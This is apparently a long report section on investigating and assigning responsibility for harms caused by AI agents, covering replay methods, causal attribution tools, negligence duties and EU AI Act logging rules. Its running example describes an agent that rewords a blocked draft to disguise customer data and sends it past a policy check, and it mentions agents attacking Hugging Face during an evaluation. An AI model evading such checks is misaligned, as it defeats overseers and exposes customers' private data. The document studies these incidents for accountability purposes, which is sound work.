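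Replay doesn't always test the citations either. In some of Du and Chen's simulations, removing a message automatically removes every order that cited it. This builds in the assumption that the citing agent would have done nothing without the message, but an investigator would need to find out whether that is true. Rerunning the agent without the message would test it.

Even an accurate citation can mislead. Du and Chen describe an insider who programs an agent to issue a dangerous order whenever a message from an innocent party appears, and to cite that message. Without the message there would be no accident, so the innocent party is a cause. They ran this attack and a related one in 600 simulated incidents, and the innocent party's degree reached 1 every time. Audita avoids finding that party at fault only because it separately checks whether the party broke a duty.

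### What a replay must restore

Counterfactual replay means running an incident again with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should support the claim in this way, or with a method validated against such reruns. The investigator has to restore the following to the moment before the change:

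- the state of the world, such as files, databases and mailboxes;
- the state of the running program, including open connections and its position in any stream of random numbers;
- the visible history, meaning the messages and tool results that the model reads before it decides.

To test whether the block notice led B to disguise the private data, an investigator would restore everything to the moment after the block, then run B both with the original notice and with neutral text of the same length. Because only the text differs, any reliable difference between the two sets of results comes from what B read. If the block had also changed something else, such as B's account permissions, the investigator would need to restart from before the block to measure its whole effect.

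The history has to include the source of each message as well as its text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who took false statements from a model's own reasoning and presented the identical text as coming from a user, a tool or the model's memory. This raised the rate at which the models explicitly corrected the statements by 23 to 93 percentage points. A log without the sources would therefore not support a faithful replay.

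Restoring the world outside the agent is often harder. The outside service in the email case belongs to another company, and its data may have changed since. A careless rerun could also send the private data to the recipient again. Shah uses mocked tools, which imitate real ones without having real effects, and doesn't cover tools with real side effects. But if the agent makes a new request during the replay, the investigator has to guess what the real tool would have returned.

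### Resampling an agent's decisions

Causal Agent Replay, which Shah describes, looks for the decision that caused a failure within one agent's run. It keeps the steps before a chosen point as recorded, has the model make the next decision again, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times and measures how often the bad outcome still happens. It can also force a particular action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the history, or switch to another model from that point on.

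Repeating an irrelevant step can change the outcome, because the agent also makes the later decisions again. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which a new decision clearly changes the outcome. Suppose that step 1 of a run is irrelevant and that at step 2 the agent decides to disclose private data in 30% of runs. Repeating either step lowers the disclosure rate from 100% in the recorded run to 30%, while repeating step 3 changes nothing, so the rule correctly gives step 2.

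That rule can't divide responsibility between steps that cause a failure only in combination. For these, Shah uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages how much each step adds across all combinations of the others. In a synthetic test, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and each went wrong in 30% of repeats. Repeating both steps therefore cut the chance of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.3² = 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps and almost nothing to a third.

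Audita would give both steps a degree of 1, because correcting either one would have prevented the failure. Shapley values add up to the total effect, so an insurer could use them as shares, although the mathematics doesn't make those shares fair. A party's "responsibility" score of 0.45 or 1 would mean little unless the report named the measure.

Shah checked both methods only against synthetic models with known answers. The tool is also designed to report how closely a replay matches the original actions, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the paper gives no such figure.

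### Identical snapshots that replayed differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured how faithful replays were in AgentCE-Bench, a test environment for agents. They wrote software to save and restore snapshots of the environment, and chose 24 states partway through tasks. A fixed program that knew the correct answers, not a language model, continued each task and retried any tool call that failed.

With random tool failures switched off, restored snapshots had the same digest as the originals in all 144 checks, which covered 108 distinct states. When tool calls failed at random, five copies restored from the same snapshot behaved differently from one another in 17 of 24 states at a 5% failure rate and in 22 of 24 at a 20% rate, although their digests still matched.

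The researchers traced this to the stream of random numbers that decided which calls failed. The snapshot didn't record the program's position in that stream. They repeated the experiment with seeds, starting values that make a random stream reproducible, and compared each continuation with the original live run.

| Continuation compared with the live run | States that diverged, 5% failure rate | States that diverged, 20% failure rate |
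|---|---|---|
| New run from the start, same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored, one seed per state | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored, same seed for all states | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored along with the stream's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Five copies restored from the same seeded snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states, at both failure rates, because each restarted the same random stream from the beginning. The live run had already used part of that stream. With one seed per state, the copies diverged from the live run about as often as if they had used unrelated random numbers. An investigator who checked only that repeated replays matched each other would have wrongly concluded that they reproduced the live run.

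This kind of error could lead an investigator to identify the wrong cause. Suppose the investigator removes the block notice from B's history and replays the run, but this time the outside service happens to time out. B then has no private data to disclose, and the investigator concludes that the notice caused the disclosure.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore propose that anyone who relies on a replay should publish a replay certificate. It would report how often restored runs agree with a separate reference run that has the original history, and whether that rate meets a threshold fixed in advance. The reference could be the live run or one rebuilt from the recorded steps, but not another copy of the same snapshot. They found no earlier method that reported such a measurement. Audita's exact mode has a similar safeguard and stops if an unedited replay doesn't reproduce the recorded run. It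 also stores the random seed and model version with each message, which ordinary agent logs usually omit.

The experiment is good evidence that matching digests and agreement between copies are inadequate checks. It reveals little about how often replay tools fail, because it involved one missing item in the researchers' own snapshot software. The researchers also chose which seeded results to treat as primary after seeing them. In a second environment, AppWorld, the few restored copies all matched, but only after the researchers fixed another fault, in which the software silently ignored restored database files and kept using old copies in memory.

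The task's final grade was the same in every run because the program kept retrying until it succeeded, so comparing only the grades would not have revealed the divergence. A language model might respond to a failed call by choosing another tool or giving up, but the experiment didn't measure this. It also didn't measure whether any finding about the cause of a failure would have changed.

### Replaying hosted models

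Many companies use models hosted on a provider's servers. Exact replay is usually impossible in this case, even if the company restores everything on its own side. The provider processes requests from many customers together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting small differences in rounding can change one token and then everything after it. This can happen even when the model is set to always choose its most likely token.

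Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a hosted model and compared four pairs of responses. The two responses differed in every pair, while a system they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. Four pairs is a tiny sample, and an intermediary may have discarded the seed. Even on hardware the investigator controls, Du and Chen get exact replays only when they run them one at a time on an otherwise idle server.

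For hosted models, Audita runs the incident many times with the proposed cause and many times without it. It reports the cause only if the observed rate of the outcome falls by at least δ + 2ε, where δ is the margin set in advance and

ε = √(ln(4/α) / 2n)

Here n is the number of runs of each kind and α is the accepted chance of reporting a cause whose true effect is smaller than δ. With α at 5% and 100 runs of each kind, ε is about 0.15, so the observed drop must exceed the margin δ by about 30 percentage points.

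This is a serious problem for rare failures. Suppose B discloses private data in 1% of reruns when nothing is changed. Removing the true cause can lower that rate by at most one percentage point, and the formula would require about 88,000 runs of each kind to confirm a drop of that size. A less cautious statistical test would need far fewer runs, but the incidents that lead to disputes may often be ones that seldom recur.

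Statistical replay also supports a weaker claim than exact replay. An exact replay can show that B would not have disclosed the data in this run without the block notice, while repeated runs can show only that the notice makes disclosure more likely in runs like this one. Suppose B discloses the data in 90% of reruns with the notice and 40% without it. If the notice never prevents a disclosure, then 40 of every 90 disclosures would have happened anyway, and the other 50, or about 56%, would not have happened without the notice. That might persuade a court that asks what is more likely than not, but the company could still argue that this email was one of the 40.

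The other side could also question whether the reruns used the same system. Audita reports an action-match score, the share of replayed actions that match the recorded ones, and a low score suggests the system has changed. The provider may have withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident, and an outside investigator could then rerun it only with the provider's help.

Some causal claims can be tested without rerunning the model. The policy check and the mail system in the email case are ordinary software, and an investigator with the right versions and settings can usually test them exactly. They could give the policy check a copy of the second draft with the private data clearly labelled and see whether it blocks the email. They could also confirm that the mail system won't send the email without approval. Neither test would explain why B reworded the draft, but together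 they could establish that the check failed to recognise the data and that the email could not have gone out without the employee's approval.

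## Who failed in a duty

Even if the disclosure would not have happened without the employee's approval, the employee may have done nothing wrong. If the company asked employees only to confirm the recipient's address, and this employee did so, the company's rule may be at fault.

Two of the simulated factory accidents in Du and Chen show the difference between involvement and culpability. In the accident with the missing halt, the supervisor and the sender of the ordinary order to move have the same degree of responsibility. But only the supervisor broke a duty, so Audita reports the sender as involved but not culpable.

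In the other accident, two planners each order a robot to speed up, but planner 2 does so without a required review. A lock stops planner 2's order from taking effect, and planner 1's order causes the accident. Planner 2 was negligent, but its negligence did not contribute to the accident, so Audita reports the breach and clears planner 2 of the accident. As with the queued order, the messages alone would not show that planner 2's order had no effect. The company should still deal with the lapse, because a lock may not stop the order next time.

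### The four parts of negligence

Negligence is the area of civil law that deals with harm caused by carelessness. A claimant must prove a duty, a breach of that duty, causation and harm. Audita fills in each of these elements from a record, as the table shows for agent B in the email case.

| Part | Where Audita gets the answer | Email case |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | A machine-readable register of duties and delegations | B must run a redaction step between fetching customer data and sending external email |
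| Breach | The party's own signed messages, and any required action it never took | The record contains no redaction step |
| Causation | The causal analysis, checked by reruns | With redaction, the email goes out without the private data |
| Harm | A condition that the operator declares, with a measure of severity | Private data reached an outsider |

A program can identify who failed in a duty only if somebody wrote the duty down in a form the program can check. Many of a company's obligations to its customers exist only in statutes, contracts and custom.

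Audita tests for breach under two standards: the party's specification and what a reasonable agent would have done. Courts decide what was reasonable after hearing both sides, but Audita needs a program that can compute the answer, so somebody has to define reasonable conduct in advance.

The causation part has a gap in its formal definition. Du and Chen describe it as a test of whether the violation made a difference, but their definition requires only that the party broke some duty and has a degree of responsibility above zero. Suppose a planner skips the review for one order, with no effect, and then sends a second order that complies with every rule but causes an accident. The planner meets both conditions, although its breach did not contribute to the accident. A court would want the breach itself to have caused the harm.

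Severity is easy to measure in the factory, where Du and Chen use the robot's kinetic energy at the moment it comes too close to a worker, but there is no comparable unit for the severity of a leaked medical detail.

Hu and colleagues propose a dictionary that links each component to the party that developed, deployed or maintained it, so that findings about software can be connected to people and institutions. For B, these could be three different parties, and the dictionary would need to state which of them was supposed to set up the redaction step.

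### What recorded conduct can establish

Audita accepts only duties that a program can check from a party's own signed messages, the required actions it didn't take, and the signed messages it received. Accusations do not count as evidence. If agent A writes that B skipped the redaction step, A's message affects the finding on B only if B received it and had a duty to respond.

Given such duties, Theorem 1 guarantees that Audita never finds a party culpable if its recorded conduct met its duties. Under the same conditions as Audita's guarantees against tampering, this holds even if other parties conspire against it, forge messages or delete entries. The proof is short because culpability requires a breach, and the breach test uses only the party's own conduct and inputs. Du and Chen acknowledge that the theorem is "sound by careful construction".

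This protected the innocent party in the insider's framing attack described earlier. The theorem does not protect against a badly written duty, so a party that broke an absurd rule could still be found culpable.

Theorem 2 deals with the people behind the framing. It applies when the victim fulfilled its duties, exact replay is possible, and someone has declared a reference policy for each party, describing how that party should have behaved. If other parties' departures from these policies increased the victim's involvement, there is a smallest set of departures whose reversal removes the increase. Audita can list that set, name the parties behind it and grade each one's contribution. Anyone with access to the system can check the list by replaying two runs.

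An insider can frame an innocent party without causing the accident. Suppose two robots are due to pass through a corridor, and either would come too close to a worker. The insider sends the second robot another way, so the accident now depends entirely on the first robot, whose route an innocent party chose. The accident would have happened without the insider's change, so a search for its causes would miss the insider. Du and Chen therefore search for what made the accident depend on the innocent party's choice.

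The answer depends on the reference policy, because the insider would not have departed from a declared policy that allowed either route. Tracing the insider also doesn't establish fault. Audita finds a framer culpable only if the departure broke a duty, and rerouting a robot may not have broken one. This rule protects people who change course for good reason. In one test, an attacker arranged for a supervisor's justified halt to look like the framing. Audita identified the true attacker in all 330 cases and never found the supervisor culpable. Du and Chen derived these attacks from their own theorems, so the tests mainly confirm that the software matches the proofs.

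Theorem 4 sets a limit on every standard of this kind. It has two premises:

1. The standard judges a party only on its recorded conduct and inputs.
2. A party can keep all its duties and still make a mistake that causes harm.

No standard for judging whether an agent failed in its duty can both clear every agent that complied and catch every harmful mistake. Suppose an agent's duty is to run a redaction tool and send only what the tool passes. The agent does so, but the tool overlooks a sentence about a customer's illness. The standard must then either miss a harmful mistake or fault an agent that complied.

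The company could replace the duty with "never send private information". To apply this rule, an auditor would need a program that recognises all private information, which is the task the redaction tool failed at. Du and Chen prove a general version of this under a further assumption, roughly that a compliant agent could have arrived at any answer, right or wrong. An auditor could then use any standard that meets both demands to tell right answers from wrong ones for the task under audit. Du and Chen choose to clear honest mistakes, as negligence law does. The injured customer therefore gets no finding against B, although the company may have broken its own duty by relying on a poor tool.

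### One record, two standards

Du and Chen also held the causal facts fixed and changed only the duty standard. The degrees of responsibility stayed the same, but the findings on culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. This shows that a complete causal analysis can leave the question of fault open. Du and Chen do not report how many cases this covers or which standards they compared. The percentage depends on how much those standards differ, so it cannot be used to estimate how often real verdicts would flip.

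In the email case, the same log and the same causes can lead to different findings about whether the employee failed in a duty. Suppose the log records that the employee opened the draft and approved it three seconds later. The employee complied if the standard only requires approving each external email before it goes out, but three seconds was probably not enough if the standard requires reading each email and checking it for customer data.

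A record that lists the employee as "culpable" means little without the standard used to judge the employee. The record should include the exact text and version of the duty, who set it, and when it came into force. The date matters because a company that writes its own register of duties could add a duty for the employee after the complaint, or remove one of the company's. If the company files the register with an outside party before the incident, an investigator can detect these changes, but the company can still write duties that favour it from the start.

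### The responsibility gap

Audita assumes that if an agent causes harm, an investigator can look for someone who failed in a duty. Some philosophers doubt that there is always such a person. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, trace this doubt to Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. On their summary, his argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person could have predicted it.
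2. Nobody can predict the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning, even in principle.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

The best reply is to dispute the first premise, because people can be at fault for a harm without having been able to predict exactly how it would happen. The company could not have predicted that B would reword a blocked draft, but it could easily have foreseen that an agent with customer records and an email account might disclose something private. Hu and colleagues define foreseeability accordingly, as what a reasonably informed party in the same role should have anticipated, so a company that fails to test its agent can't escape fault by pleading ignorance.

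This reply narrows the gap but does not close it. If every party took reasonable care and the agent still did something nobody could have been expected to foresee, nobody was at fault, and an accountability record would accurately show that. Tibebu and Shemtaga also describe a view, which they attribute to Königs (2022), that such cases are not a serious problem because existing institutions can handle them. Insurance and compensation funds are plausible examples.

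### Many hands

The problem of many hands is older than AI, and concerns harm to which many people each contribute a little. Hu and colleagues apply it to agents that combine models, skills and platforms from different companies. The argument has three steps:

1. A party deserves blame only if its own contribution was seriously wrong.
2. When many parties build an agent, each may contribute something that is harmless alone and has passed its own review.
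3. The combination can therefore cause serious harm for which no party deserves blame.

Better records don't answer this argument by themselves. The best reply is that somebody can have a duty covering the combination. If the company must test its skills together before it lets an agent use them, then it commits a serious wrong by not testing them, and the second premise no longer holds. Hu and colleagues recommend such tests for every new component. But the number of combinations grows quickly, so a company could realistically test only some of them.

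Du and Chen showed how a duty to check others' work can make a party answerable for a mistake that began elsewhere. In their experiment, several language-model agents solved maths problems, and another agent combined the answers under a declared rule. They expected few failures to have joint causes, but 138 of 145 involved both an agent that made an error and the combining agent, which would have prevented the bad result if it had fulfilled its duty. Du and Chen planted the faults and wrote the duty, so this proportion may not hold in other settings.

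If nobody had a duty to test the combination, an investigator can't find that anyone breached it. The record can still show where a duty was missing, which would help whoever writes the rules for the next agent.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga go further and claim to prove that responsibility sometimes cannot be divided among individuals at all. Their theorem concerns groups in which people and agents influence each other in a loop. For example, B drafts an email, the employee comments, and B adapts to the comments. The theorem sets four conditions for any division of responsibility:

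1. *Attributability*: only parties that had a causal effect on the outcome receive a share.
2. *Foreseeability bound*: a party's share can't exceed the probability it could have given to the outcome, based on its own action and what it knew.
3. *Non-vacuity*: at least one party receives more than some minimum share.
4. *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem measures an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers. One is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve. The other is how much of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known. Let Λ be the lowest such product among the agents in these loops, and let *n* be the number of parties in the smallest loop that includes both a person and an agent. The proof then has four steps:

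1. Some outcome depends only on the parties in the loop, so by attributability only they can receive shares.
2. None of them can predict the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, so the foreseeability bound limits each share to 1 − Λ.
3. The shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ).
4. If Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, this total is less than 1, which contradicts completeness.

The proof does not need non-vacuity. For B and the employee, *n* is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If B's two autonomy scores were 0.9 and 0.8, Λ would be 0.72. Each party could then receive at most 0.28, leaving at least 0.44 of the responsibility unassigned. The theorem allows B to hold a share. If only people could hold shares, the unassigned part would be larger.

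The foreseeability bound is the assumption most open to doubt. Suppose a driver runs a red light, knowing there is a 5% chance of a crash, and hits someone. If no other party affected the crash, the bound limits the driver's share to 0.05 and leaves 0.95 unassigned. The conditions therefore conflict in an ordinary accident with one person, no AI and no loop. Most people would hold the driver fully responsible because the risk was foreseeable and the driver had no good reason to take it. On this view, foreseeability is a requirement that a party either meets or fails, and it does not cap the party's share. Hu and colleagues treat it this way.

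The driver example also casts doubt on the claim that responsibility can always be divided below the threshold. That claim requires the parties' probabilities to add up to at least 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive this from the tort-law test of causation described earlier, but that test only classifies conditions as causes or non-causes and involves no probabilities.

Completeness is also questionable, because Audita's degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, and courts can hold each of several defendants liable for all of an indivisible harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite that legal rule as a precedent for alternatives to individual shares. They also acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if the causal condition applies to the group as a whole. If the shares had to add up to only a fraction γ, the threshold would rise to 1 − γ/*n*. With γ at 0.5, the threshold for B and the employee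 would be 0.75, and B's score of 0.72 would fall below it.

The paper's computer experiments can't settle these doubts. Tibebu and Shemtaga used the theorem's own formula to calculate the unassigned share for 3,000 randomly generated groups, and they present the results only as a check of internal consistency. They also assume the autonomy scores in their worked examples. For a trading system with a smallest loop of three, the assumed scores give 0.621, just under the threshold of 0.667.

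These objections don't refute the paper's narrower point that an audit after an incident can't change what anyone could have foreseen before it. If fault depends on foresight, records help prevent a gap only when someone studies them early enough to learn how the agent behaves.

### The responsibility tensor

Hu and colleagues avoid a shortfall by assigning whatever is left over to institutions, such as regulators and certification bodies, that could have closed the gap and did not. They divide the rest among the companies and people in the deployment chain. A party's causal contribution to a harm is

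κ = Pr(harm in the actual run) − Pr(harm with the party's decisions removed or neutralised)

A party's share is proportional to κ if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and is zero otherwise. The responsibility tensor is a three-dimensional table of these shares by party, harm and type of responsibility. The paper discusses eight types: law, morality, standards, regulation, ethics, values, practice and professionalism. The types have weights that add up to 1, and a party's overall share is the weighted sum of its entries.

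The paper's example incident comes from WebArena, a test environment in which agents carry out tasks on websites. A monitor sorted partly completed runs into states and scored each state for the risk that the task would soon fail. Hu and colleagues then assigned responsibility for the high-risk behaviour. The last column of the table adds what an investigator would still need for a finding of negligence.

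| Evidence | Assigned to | Still needed for negligence |
|---|---|---|
| A poorly matched search query, a quarter of the way through; risk 0.510 | The skill's developer, under standards and practice | A duty to set search limits, proof that the skill lacked them, and a rerun with limits |
| A detour to an outside search engine, 40% of the way through; risk 0.434 | The platform operator, under regulation and professionalism | A duty to restrict browsing, and a rerun with the restriction |
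| No test of the components together | The agent's developer, under standards | A duty to run such a test, and evidence that it would have revealed the problem |

The risk scores predict failure but do not measure κ. An agent might search badly because it is already lost, in which case better search limits would not help. Attributing the poor query to the skill's developer is also an interpretation, since a weak model or a vague user request could have produced the same query. The example names no specific harm and puts no numbers in the tensor, so it shows how one might fill in the table but does not test whether the result would be correct.

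People would set the weights. Hu and colleagues want the parties to record them before deployment, under rules for the particular field, but do not specify how to choose them. They argue that this makes disagreements about values visible, so that people can contest them. Fixing the weights early also prevents anyone from choosing them to suit a particular incident. A platform operator with influence over the weights could still favour the types of responsibility on which it expects to do well.

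The choice of weights can greatly change each party's share. Suppose the skill's developer has entries of 0.6 each for standards and practice, the platform operator has entries of 0.6 each for regulation and professionalism, and all other entries are zero. If standards and practice have weights of 0.3 each, and regulation and professionalism 0.1 each, the developer's share is 0.36 and the operator's is 0.12. Swapping the two pairs of weights would reverse the shares. This conflicts with the rule that shares are proportional to causal contribution, because changing the weights doesn't change what either party caused. The rule holds only if somebody adjusts the entries to cancel the effect of the weights, and then the weights would serve no purpose.

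The tensor also handles the factory cases differently from Audita. The sender of the ordinary order to move would receive a positive share of responsibility if the accident was foreseeable, even though it kept every duty. The planner whose order never took effect would receive no share, so the result would not show that it skipped a review. When two planners' orders are each enough to cause an accident, κ is zero for both because it relies on the but-for test. Institutions would then bear all the responsibility unless other parties contributed. The first result may suit someone who wants to spread the cost of foreseeable risks, but the other two would be hard to defend to an injured worker.

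### Strict liability

A simpler approach is to make the deployer pay for any harm its agent causes, whether or not anyone was careless. This is strict liability, and it supports an objection to detailed records:

1. The main purpose of assigning responsibility is to decide who pays.
2. Under strict liability, the deployer pays regardless of fault.
3. Detailed records of duties and breaches are therefore unnecessary.

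The objection is largely right about the injured party's claim. A customer suing the company over the email would not have to prove that B skipped the redaction step or that the employee approved the draft carelessly. Strict liability would also compensate victims of honest mistakes, even where Audita would find nobody culpable. The customer would still have to show that the company's agent sent the email and that the disclosure caused harm, which requires a reliable record of identity, action and causation but not of fault.

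But the first premise is too narrow. After paying the customer, the company may want to recover the money from the contractor that built B or the author of the skill, and its contracts with them may well make that depend on who failed to do what. An insurer needs to know whether the disclosure was a freak event or the result of a habit, such as approving emails in three seconds. A regulator may want to punish carelessness separately from compensating its victims.

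The company also has to decide what to fix. In Du and Chen's simulations, one correction guided by Audita's verdict prevented 2.4 times as much physical harm as one random correction. Random correction is a weak baseline, since a competent engineer would presumably do better, but the result suggests that knowing who failed in which duty has practical value even when who pays is already settled.

Strict liability would therefore weaken the case for requiring the deployer to keep detailed records of fault, because a deployer that always pays has its own reasons to find out what went wrong. The case remains stronger for the contractor and the skill's author, who may hold the only evidence of their own mistakes and have little reason to preserve it.

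## What laws and standards require of the record

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs only from systems it classes as high-risk, and the customer-mail agent in the email case is probably not one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, shows two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. Annex III lists uses, such as evaluating creditworthiness, filtering job applications, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who receives public benefits. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices and lifts, and some AI systems related to those products count as high-risk. Neither annex lists answering customers' emails.

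If the company is a lender and agent B evaluates a customer's creditworthiness before writing to them, B falls under Annex III. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the Act never mentions agents, so the classification depends on what the system does. The article also describes an exception for systems that do not materially influence a decision, but says an agent that acts on its own results probably could not use it often.

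The logging duty would not cover some of the agents discussed so far. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into a part of Annex I to which only a few articles of the Act apply, none of them about logging. A logging duty for a factory robot like those in Du and Chen's simulations would therefore usually have to come from machinery law. The Act also excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. This exclusion would probably have covered OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation, although the evaluation's transcripts became the main evidence of how the agents attacked Hugging Face.

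### When the duties begin

As of October 2026, the Act's logging duties do not yet apply to anyone. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the amending law was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered through Annex I.

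Work from before July 2026 often gives the old date for the high-risk requirements. Kurtz and Krawiecka wrote in April that the most significant of these take effect on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security calls that date enforceable but notes that a delay was under negotiation. Both were right at the time, but a company that relies on them now would think it was already in breach.

Many agents may remain exempt for longer. If the lender puts B into service in November 2027, the logging duties apply to B only if its design changes significantly after 2 December. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Replacing B's language model or adding a skill might count as a significant change, but a lender could dispute either. It is even less clear how the rule would apply to an agent that rewrites its own instructions, because its behaviour can change a lot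 without anyone redesigning it.

### What the Act asks for

The Act divides duties between a provider and a deployer. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a contractor builds B and the lender puts it into service under the lender's name, the lender is both provider and deployer.

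| Question | Answer in the Act | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Who must keep the record? | The provider and the deployer, each for the logs under its control | 19, 26 |
| What must it cover? | Events relevant to three purposes | 12 |
| For how long? | A period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise | 19, 26 |
| In what format? | None prescribed; where relevant, the provider's instructions must explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs | 12, 13 |
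| Who may check it? | A competent authority that makes a reasoned request to the provider; deployers must cooperate with authorities | 21, 26 |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after it reaches the market, and help the deployer monitor its operation. Establishing who was responsible for a particular action is not one of these purposes.

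This affects what engineers build. The appliedAI Institute's guidance on record-keeping links the second purpose to drift detection, or watching for gradual changes in a model's data or performance. A drift report might show the lender that B's credit scores have become less accurate since the spring, but it would not help an investigator find out who approved one email.

Article 12 prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Those systems must at least be able to record when each use began and ended, which reference database they searched, the input that produced a match, and which people verified the result. Help Net Security overlooks this list when it writes that the Act requires no specific fields, though its description is correct for a credit agent.

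A provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market, but has to keep the logs of what it did for only six months if that suits its purpose. A customer who discovers the disclosure after eight months might therefore find a full description of how B was supposed to work but no record of the email. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that data protection law can change the deployer's minimum period, and that financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. If the lender counts as a financial institution, financial services law may give the customer more time.

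A provider that learns its system presents a risk must immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it. The Act does not specifically require the logs to contain what the investigation needs. A lender could comply without storing the model version, the random seed or the full text that B read before it reworded the draft, and the investigator would then be unable to replay the run.

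The Act does not specifically require protection against editing either, as Help Net Security acknowledges. An investigator can still check an unsigned log against the recipient's copy of the email, the mail provider's records and the employee's account. The Help Net Security article therefore overstates the problem when it argues that logs have no value as evidence if they can be silently altered and the company can't show otherwise. Its author is building a product that signs agent logs, and recommends such a design as satisfying the aim of Article 12. Signatures would make the lender's log harder to dispute, but would not add the events needed for the three purposes.

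### Logs held by several companies

The words "under their control" limit the retention duty considerably. If the contractor runs B on its own servers, the lender may have no log to keep, and the contractor may be neither the provider nor the deployer. The outside service that returned the private data has its own log, which B did not generate.

The Act deals with this partly through contracts. Anyone who supplies a tool, service or component for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the provider specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The lender could use the agreement to make the service preserve its log, although the Act does not expressly require such a term.

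This arrangement depends on the provider knowing its suppliers in advance. In the email case, B chose the third-party skill during the run, when there was no time to negotiate an agreement. The lender would have to restrict B to skills whose suppliers had already signed one. Tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence are also exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. If the skill was free and open-source, its author would not owe the lender an agreement.

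A company can also become a provider without building anything. Suppose the contractor sells B as an ordinary mail agent and the lender starts using it to evaluate credit. The lender then takes on the provider's duties because it changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. The contractor must supply documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn B into a high-risk system. A cautious contractor will presumably always include that restriction, and the lender would then have to get the information some other way.

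Which authority may inspect an agent's logs depends on who made the underlying model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments generally give the EU's AI Office sole supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer. National authorities would supervise most others. If two high-risk agents were involved in the same incident, different authorities could therefore supervise them, each with access to only one agent's logs.

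The table does not list the customer whose data got out as someone who may check the record. The logging articles give access to authorities, which must keep what they obtain confidential. The customer would have to complain to an authority or rely on other law, such as the EU's data protection rules, which still apply alongside the Act.

### The draft logging standards

Technical standards may eventually specify what a log should contain. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that follows none must describe in detail how it met the requirements.

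Two draft standards deal with logging. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing prEN 18229-1, which sets out terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18229-1*). The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. The other, ISO/IEC 24970, is an international standard that covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, according to its ISO catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that it had just reached its final draft stage. ISO's entry lists it as in final production, which takes up to seven weeks, so it may be out by now. Its European version is planned for 14 June 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

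These dates leave providers about six months before the duties for credit agents begin, if there are no further delays. The EU also has to publish the references before any presumption applies. Orrick reports that difficulties with technical standards helped cause the postponement.

The standards may not help much to establish who was responsible for an agent's action. ISO designed its standard for use with a risk management system, and neither standard's published description mentions delegation, approval or disputes between companies. If the final European standard has no field for approvals, a lender could be presumed to comply with Article 12 even though its log could not show whether anyone approved the email.

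### The United States and Singapore

Outside the EU, government bodies have so far addressed agents mainly through standards and guidance. Mih and colleagues cite the AI Agent Standards Initiative of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. They say that both are moving in the same direction as the EU, but that none of the three has settled on a record format.

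Neither the NIST initiative nor the Singapore guidance would by itself require the lender to keep any records, since NIST does not regulate companies and guidance is not law. But a customer or insurer could write their recommendations into a contract, and a court deciding whether the lender took reasonable care might consider what official guidance advised at the time.

NIST's cybersecurity centre began a separate project in 2026 on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka take this as a sign that authoritative US standards are coming. Judging by the project's subject, such a standard would help an investigator establish which agent sent the email and what permission it held. The investigator would need other evidence to establish whether the employee approved this email and whether anyone had failed in a duty.

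Mih and colleagues predict that regulators will ask for records that an outside party can check, not ones the operator merely asserts. The EU text does not require this. It lets an authority see the logs, but the lender can produce and store them itself and never file anything with an outsider. The draft presents the regulatory trend as evidence of demand for its approach but does not claim that following the approach satisfies any law.

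### The email record under the EU rules

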